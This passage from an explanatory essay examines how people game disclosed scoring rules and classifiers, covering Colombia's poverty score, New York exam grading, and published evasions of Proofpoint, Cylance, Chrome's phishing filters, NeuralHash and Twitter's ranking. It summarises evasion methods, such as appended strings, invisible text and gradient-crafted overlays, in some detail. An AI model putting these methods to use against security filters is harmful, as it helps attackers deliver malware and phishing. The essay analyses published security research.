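A table in the appendix fits the main result less well. It repeats the comparison for people who had never been paid in a simple week for any of the behaviours in the rule, and who therefore had no practice at faking them. In this group, the standard rule's error was lower when disclosed ($4.68) than when secret ($5.12), as was the robust rule's ($4.11 and $4.41). The October 2025 draft describes these results as similar. That description fits the comparison between the two disclosed rules, where the robust rule's error was still 12% smaller, but not the comparison between secrecy and disclosure.

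The odd figure may come from the averaging. The smaller group contributed 1,155 of the 1,344 weekly observations of the secret rules. If every observation counted equally, this group's total squared error would be larger than that of the full group it belongs to, which is impossible. Some small groups of people must therefore have counted for much more than others, and the $5.12 has a large standard error of 45 cents. The check neither supports nor refutes the 23%. People with practice may also have been better at using the formula.

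The choice of characteristics probably made gaming look more harmful than it would be for a typical characteristic. The researchers preferred characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. They added that criterion after registering their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, though the plan does include the comparisons between the two kinds of rule and between levels of transparency.

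Phone use was also a weak predictor of what the app was designed to estimate. Ten phone features explained only 2.6% of the variation in income, so paying everybody the same amount would have raised the typical error by only about 1%. The rule therefore had little accuracy to lose from disclosure. A lender with years of repayment data might have a more accurate rule and so more to lose.

Other features of the design could have led people to game the rule more or less than real borrowers would. The total payments were about the size of a typical phone loan, but most of that was the baseline, which people got without doing anything. Under the income rule, ten extra calls earned about six cents. Borrowers who could get a larger loan by making ten calls would probably try harder. But few lenders would give applicants a three-line formula and a calculator, and a disclosed rule with hundreds of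 features would be much harder to use, at least for people without software.

### How scores near a cut-off reveal gaming

The Kenyan researchers could detect gaming because they decided at random who saw the rule. Investigators of real institutions can rarely do this, but they can sometimes find evidence of gaming near a fixed cut-off. If people change their scores just enough to get past it, there will be more cases than expected on the favourable side and fewer on the other.

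Suppose a family qualifies for a benefit if its poverty score is 47 or lower, and honest answers would put 1,000 families at each whole-number score from 43 to 57. An official who knows the formula changes the answers of 60% of the families at 48, 49 and 50 so that they score exactly 47. There are now 2,800 families at 47 and 400 at 48. If the answers were honest, we wouldn't expect a sevenfold drop between neighbouring scores, so the drop suggests that somebody who knew the cut-off changed them.

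Suppose instead that the official doesn't know the formula but understates what every family owns, which lowers every score by five points. Another 5,000 families qualify, compared with 1,800 in the first case. But the whole distribution shifts by the same amount, so there is no break at 47. Clustering therefore reveals gaming only when people can aim for the threshold, and a smooth distribution doesn't rule out cheating.

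A break can also appear without manipulation. Some totals may be more common because of how the questions combine, or a policy may treat families differently on either side of the cutoff. An investigator has to rule these out with other evidence, such as scores from before anyone knew the formula.

### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombia used a score to decide which families could get social benefits, and families that scored 47 or below qualified. Interviewers asked about a family's home, possessions and members, and a formula turned the answers into the score. After July 1997, local officials learned the formula. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at 47.

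The formula itself can't explain the excess of scores at 47, because it would have produced the same excess before 1997. Camacho and Conover also compared the official scores with independent household surveys, whose answers nobody had a reason to falsify. The surveys showed no break at 47, so Colombia did not have an unusual number of families just poor enough to qualify. Interviewing more people in poor districts wouldn't explain the break either, since that would add families at many low scores, not only at the cut-off.

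The answers suggest that officials manipulated the scores. Some groups of families had identical answers, as if somebody had filled in one form and copied it. Families acting on their own might have hidden a television to lower their scores, but they would not all have given the same answers.

Officials also had a motive, because a mayor who gets a family onto the benefit rolls may win its votes, and those votes matter most in a close race. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, as one would expect if politicians were buying support. Those places may also differ in other ways, though.

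Björkegren and colleagues cite the study's estimate that the manipulation cost the equivalent of 7% of the country's budget for health and social security. They also quote its mention of stories about families moving or hiding their possessions, and even "borrowing and lending children".

The public was learning about the cut-off in the same years as officials were learning the formula, so some of the change may have come from families. Much of the gaming, though, was done by officials, who were not the ones being scored. Cofone and Strandburg assume in their argument about gaming that most people can't alter the data a classifier uses, but the Colombian officials could do so with hardly any effort. In terms of the Kenyan model, c was close to zero for every answer on the form, so a robust rule would have had no answers left to put weight on.

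Colombia's score was not a machine-learned classifier, but that matters less, because an official who knows a formula and a cut-off can work out which answers to change whether a committee or a computer set the weights. It mattered more that the same people collected the data, knew the rule and gained from the result. Colombia might have prevented much of the damage by having outsiders check a sample of the interviews, even if everyone knew the formula.

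People can change their answers without knowing the scoring formula. Björkegren and colleagues also mention research from Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to understate their ownership by 16% in a later survey. Nobody had told them what weight a television carried, but they could infer from the question alone that owning one might count against them.

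### Graders who know the pass mark

In a similar case, New York's high school exit exams, nobody had to disclose the pass mark because graders knew it from the start. Dee and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied scores near the pass marks and concluded that some had been manipulated. As in Colombia, the people who could move a score over the line were not the people being scored. It is easier for a grader to add two marks by reading an essay more generously than for a student to earn them by knowing more answers.

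The New York case has no equivalent of July 1997, when the people handling the scores first learned the rule, so it can't show how much knowing the rule increased gaming. It does show that the people who produce a score can game a threshold without a leak or experiments by outsiders, if they care about the result.

It is also less clear in New York that every changed score was undeserved. A grader who rereads a paper just below the pass mark may find marks that the first reading missed, which corrects a false positive (here, a student wrongly failed). But if graders reread only those papers, their corrections will all favour students. Students just above the pass mark, some of whom passed because of a generous first reading, keep their marks. The scores then cluster at the pass mark even if each correction is fair.

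## Reports from deployed security and ranking systems

Companies rarely publish the rules inside their security products, but can't always keep them secret. A mail filter may write its scores into the messages it checks, and a program on a customer's computer contains its rules. In several cases since 2016, researchers have obtained such information and shown how to use it against the product.

### Scores in returned mail

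Proofpoint sells a filter that checks companies' incoming email. The filter can add its spam scores to a message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Outsiders usually can't see these scores, but when somebody writes to an address that doesn't exist, the company's mail server may return the message with the headers attached. An attacker could write to invented addresses and read the scores in the returned messages.

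*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how an attacker could collect enough scores to train a surrogate model, study it to learn what earns a good score, and write malicious emails that score well. The aim is a false negative. The entry's description gives no success rate.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the scores could leak but disputes their value. The company gives three main reasons:

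- The leaked number was an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Most customers also used a second engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient.
- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes.

The second reason is the strongest, because if each recipient has a different rule, a copy trained on mail to invented addresses may not match the rule for any real recipient. The first is weaker, because an interim score can still show which words help, as long as the final score tends to rise and fall with it. The third depends on what the updates change, since a rule added to catch a new spam campaign may leave the weights of ordinary words unchanged. Proofpoint's response includes no test of any of these points.

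Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity. It advised customers to reject mail for non-existent addresses before such messages reach the server that sends them back. Customers could also stop adding the header, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective. Hiding the score had almost no downside for the defender, since customers mainly used the header to see how the filter had scored their mail.

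### An antivirus product with a favourite game

Cylance's antivirus product uses a neural network to decide whether a program is malicious. In 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber analysed the product and found that it relied heavily on strings, the readable text inside a program file, and strongly favoured strings from one video game. When Skylight added some of these strings to the end of malicious files, the detector let most of the files through. The added text doesn't stop the malware from working, so an attacker doesn't have to rewrite it.

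SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's programs, perhaps because the detector had been flagging them by mistake. If so, a fix for false positives caused the false negatives. Cylance could have avoided the false alarms by raising the threshold for every file, but that would have let more malware through. Whitelisting one game seems much safer, as long as attackers can't imitate the game.

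The reported success rates differ a lot. In a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claimed success with all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note on the flaw from the CERT Coordination Center, gives a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Skylight had a reason to make the flaw look serious and Cylance to make it look minor, but they may also have tested different files.

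The gap between the two rates matters less than it seems to, because an attacker with his own copy of the product can test each file before he sends it and discard the ones that fail. At a rate of 50%, he has to prepare about twice as many files as he needs, but the product would not stop half of his attacks. CERT judged that the effort would be low at either rate.

Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019 and deployed a patch by 21 July. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It called the flaw fully remediated. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. It based this judgement on attacks on other neural networks,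 such as those that recognise faces. CERT had no test results for the patched product, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

### The phishing filter in Chrome

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* had exposed most of the hidden details of Google's phishing filter by 2016, four years before Lei and colleagues attacked it. Liang, Su and colleagues studied the filter in Chromium, the open-source version of the Chrome browser. They opened a phishing page and a legitimate one, compared which parts of the program ran, and found the function that calculates the score. There they could read the threshold and the weights of all the rules.

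Google had hashed the features, and the researchers recovered them by hashing guesses, as Lei and colleagues later did. They tried phrases from collections of text in seven languages, parts of more than two million web addresses, and every combination of up to eight letters. The letter combinations alone revealed 186 single-word features in one minute.

| What Liang and colleagues recovered | Number | Share |
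|---|---|---|
| Features | 815 of 1,009 | 80.8% |
| Rules with every feature known | 1,807 of 2,130 | 84.8% |
| Rules with some features known | 196 of 2,130 | 9.2% |
| Rules with no feature known | 127 of 2,130 | 6.0% |

Hashing failed to hide the features because most of them were ordinary words and addresses, and there are few enough of those for an attacker to try them all. The hash function itself wasn't broken. Making the phrases longer wouldn't help much, since an attacker can take guesses from real web pages instead of trying every combination.

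Liang and colleagues then altered 100 recent phishing pages. One of them, which imitated Chase Bank's login page, scored 0.9986. After they added six words or phrases that the filter associates with legitimate pages, it scored 0.2784. In log-odds, the score fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, an average of 1.25 per addition. When they instead disguised four suspicious terms, for example by making a singular word plural, the page scored 0.4591. Both methods got all 100 pages past the current version of Chrome.

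An attacker can add words to a phishing page in the same colour as the background, so that the filter processes them but the victim doesn't see them. Google's engineers had expected attacks that alter a page to evade the filter to be limited or expensive, because the changes should also make the page look less like the bank's to the victim.

### Replacing readable rules with a neural network

Liang and colleagues suggested that a deep neural network would be much harder to crack, because nobody can say what its internal features mean. Google later added a neural network to Chrome's phishing protection, alongside the old filter. Miao, Feng and colleagues, including Liang, tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023).

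Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, and uses the network to compute 19 scores. One is for harmless pages, and the other 18 probably correspond to brands that phishing pages often imitate, such as Netflix or Microsoft. Each of the 18 has its own threshold.

The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers copied the network from the browser's memory. It was in a compact form that can classify images but can't calculate gradients, so they rebuilt it in a form that can.
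2. They used the gradient to change pixels in the small screenshot until every phishing score was below its threshold, and chose pixels that people were unlikely to look at.
3. They calculated changes to the full-size screenshot that would produce the altered small one when Chrome shrank it.
4. They laid these changes over the phishing page as a mostly transparent image, and let mouse clicks pass through it.

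All 135 pages they tried got past the network. Preparing each image took an average of 10.7 minutes without a graphics processor. Not knowing what the features meant hardly hindered them, because an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient. The suggestion from 2016 therefore made the rules hard to read, but attackers could still use them to get past the network.

The changes were also hard to see. Miao and colleagues showed pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each. The students correctly identified altered areas on 34% of the altered pages and reported alterations on 33% of the unaltered ones.

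The test was less realistic than the 2016 one. To keep the pages from leaking, the researchers ran them on a local server. Chromium normally doesn't check pages on local servers, so they had to modify it. They also tested only the classifier in the browser, not Google's separate blacklist of known phishing sites, which could still stop a page that the classifier passes.

Miao and colleagues also found that the 2016 method still worked on the old filter. Lei and colleagues had reported that Google retrained this filter daily, so the retraining evidently didn't remove the weakness. This is a reason to doubt Proofpoint's argument about updating every five minutes, although the two companies may change different things when they update.

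Retraining on the attack looked more promising. After the researchers trained the network on 50 of the altered pages, it caught all the other 85. Blurring out small irregularities in the screenshot, with no retraining, caught 92 of the 135. But nobody had adapted the attack to either defence. Both tests used only phishing pages, so they don't measure how many legitimate pages the changes would block.

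### Matching photos on the phone

In 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a 96-bit code and compare it with the codes of known abuse images. NeuralHash is designed to give similar-looking photos the same or nearly the same code. A neural network turns the photo into 128 numbers. Each bit of the code comes from a different weighted sum of those numbers, and is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it isn't. NeuralHash is a little like 96 linear classifiers, each with its threshold at zero.

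In August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted a version of the program that was already on Apple's devices. Somebody else soon produced two unrelated images that the program gave the same code. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, then measured how easily an attacker with the program could cause each kind of error. They used 10,000 ordinary photos. Since they couldn't use real abuse images, they built a stand-in database from 20,580 pictures of dogs.

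| | Escaping a match | Forcing a match |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | At least one bit changes | All 96 bits equal those of a database image |
| Success | 100% | 90.8% |
| Average number of steps | 5 | 1,190 |
| Similarity to the original photo (1 = identical) | 0.9999 | 0.965 |

With the same knowledge of the program, an attacker needed over 200 times as many steps to produce a false positive as a false negative, and the false positives had more visible marks. The number of bits explains most of this difference. To force a match, an attacker has to get all 96 sums on the correct side of zero, but to escape one he only has to push a single sum across, and he can choose whichever is closest.

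The 90.8% also somewhat overstates an attacker's success, because for each photo the researchers targeted the dog picture whose code was already closest. An attacker who knew the code of only one abuse image could not choose among targets.

The experiment also included an attacker who knew nothing about NeuralHash and had only an image editor. Mirroring a photo from left to right changed 29% of the bits on average, or about 28 of the 96. Rotating it by one degree changed over 5%. An attacker could store an illegal image as its mirror image and flip it back to view it. Access to the program let attackers evade detection with invisible changes, but they could also evade it without access.

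According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple replied that the extracted program was not the final version. 9to5Mac adds that Apple had never intended to keep the algorithm secret, and that outsiders could not access the database of codes they would need to cause a false match in the real system.

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from the same week, argues that the discovery changed little. It lists three protections against forged matches: the database was secret, a second secret hash would check every match, and people would look at the images before Apple reported anyone. This design follows Kerckhoffs's advice fairly closely, since Apple let outsiders learn the algorithm and kept other parts secret.

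None of the three is complete. Anyone who has an image from the database can compute its code with the extracted program, so some codes would leak. The second hash helps only if images that fool the first don't tend to fool it too, and two hashes with similar designs might share weaknesses. Human reviewers would probably recognise forged matches, but an attacker could send them a very large number.

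Educated Guesswork finds no clear defence against evasion, but notes that Apple did not design its plan around users who would try very hard to evade it. Apple intended to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, so users could avoid the check by turning off uploads.

Struppek and colleagues worry about a different attacker, a government with influence over the database. Such a government could alter political images so that their codes match entries in the database, spread them on social media, and identify the people who save them. Keeping the database secret would not prevent this attack, because the attacker helps maintain it.

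Apple withdrew the plan after criticism over privacy and security, so nobody could test the full system against forged matches. NeuralHash stayed on the devices. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash sometimes gives different-looking images the same code even without an attack. They found several such pairs among pictures of faces after about 65,000 computations.

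If the codes were random, finding a match would have taken about 280 trillion images. A set of 65,000 images contains roughly two billion pairs, and the chance that any of them would share a random 96-bit code is about 3 in 10²⁰. NeuralHash evidently maps faces to a tiny part of the range of possible codes. But these matches could be between any two faces in a large set. Matching a particular image in the database is harder, because the attacker can't choose both images.

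They found a similar problem in PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used program for the same purpose. PhotoDNA's codes have 1,152 bits and don't have to match exactly, so its operator has to set a threshold for how much they can differ. Different images became near-matches after between 25,000 and 131,000 computations, depending on this threshold.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel only needed to be able to run each program many times, without knowing its design. Microsoft has kept PhotoDNA's design secret, but outsiders still found its false positives. A limit on how often outsiders could run the program would have hindered them more.

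### Blocking somebody on Twitter

Twitter, now called X, published code from its recommendation algorithm in 2023. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218* describes an attack on the reputation score in this code. A group of users agrees to unfollow, mute, block and report the same account. Each action lowers the target's reputation score, so the algorithm treats an ordinary account as an unwelcome one, which is a false positive. The entry claims that people exploited this in the wild in March and April 2023.

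An attacker on Twitter needs only enough accounts or enough friends, because other users supply part of the evidence about each account. Unlike the competitor with the newsletter, he doesn't need access to anything his target writes.

Twitter disputed the entry, replying that users are supposed to be able to mute and block, and that it had deliberately let these actions affect the ranking. This is reasonable when people act independently, because if a thousand of them block an account, they probably have a reason, and the algorithm should learn from it. But the algorithm receives the same data when a thousand people block an account because somebody asked them to. As NVD summarises the reply, Twitter didn't explain how the algorithm would tell these situations apart.

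It is also unclear how much the published code helped attackers. Knowing the weights would let a group choose the most damaging action. If one report hurt an account as much as 20 mutes, 50 people could do as much harm with reports as 1,000 could with mutes. But anyone could guess without the code that blocking and reporting an account would hurt it. Twitter released the code at the end of March, so most of the attacks the entry dates to March must have come before the release. The entry gives no figures for how many accounts took part or how far anyone's score fell.

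### What criminals do with a leak

The Twitter entry is the only one of these reports that claims real attackers used the weakness, and it doesn't identify them. The others describe demonstrations by researchers. These are good evidence that criminals could use the same information, since most of the attacks require only ordinary equipment and some patience, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals do so.

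Reports of this kind leave out most of the information needed to estimate that. A vulnerability database lists flaws, so if a hundred products leaked their scores and attackers could use only five of the leaks, the database might list those five and omit the other 95. The reports could also miss a lot of crime, because a spammer who has trained a good copy of a filter has good reason to keep it secret, and the filter's owner may never notice.

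The reports also can't show how well the attackers would have done without the leak. Miao and colleagues studied 135 phishing pages made by real criminals, and the new image classifier caught every page before the researchers altered it. But only 20 of the pages needed any changes to get past the old filter, which suggests that the other 115 would have passed it anyway. If a criminal had used the rules published in 2016 to disguise all 135, they would probably all have passed the old filter. He might then have credited the leak with the whole result, although it would have made a difference to only 20 pages, or 15%.

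That sample isn't representative of phishing in general, because the researchers kept only pages that the image classifier could catch. Still, it shows that many criminals did not need leaked rules to evade the older filter. People could also evade other systems by simpler means, such as mirroring a photo or switching off iCloud uploads. The Kenyan fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out a lender's secret rule by applying repeatedly.

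The companies are best placed to measure the effect. Google could check how many of the phishing pages it found before and after 2016 contained invisible text with words that lower the filter's phishing score. A sharp rise after the paper appeared would be much better evidence that criminals had used its method than another demonstration that the method works.
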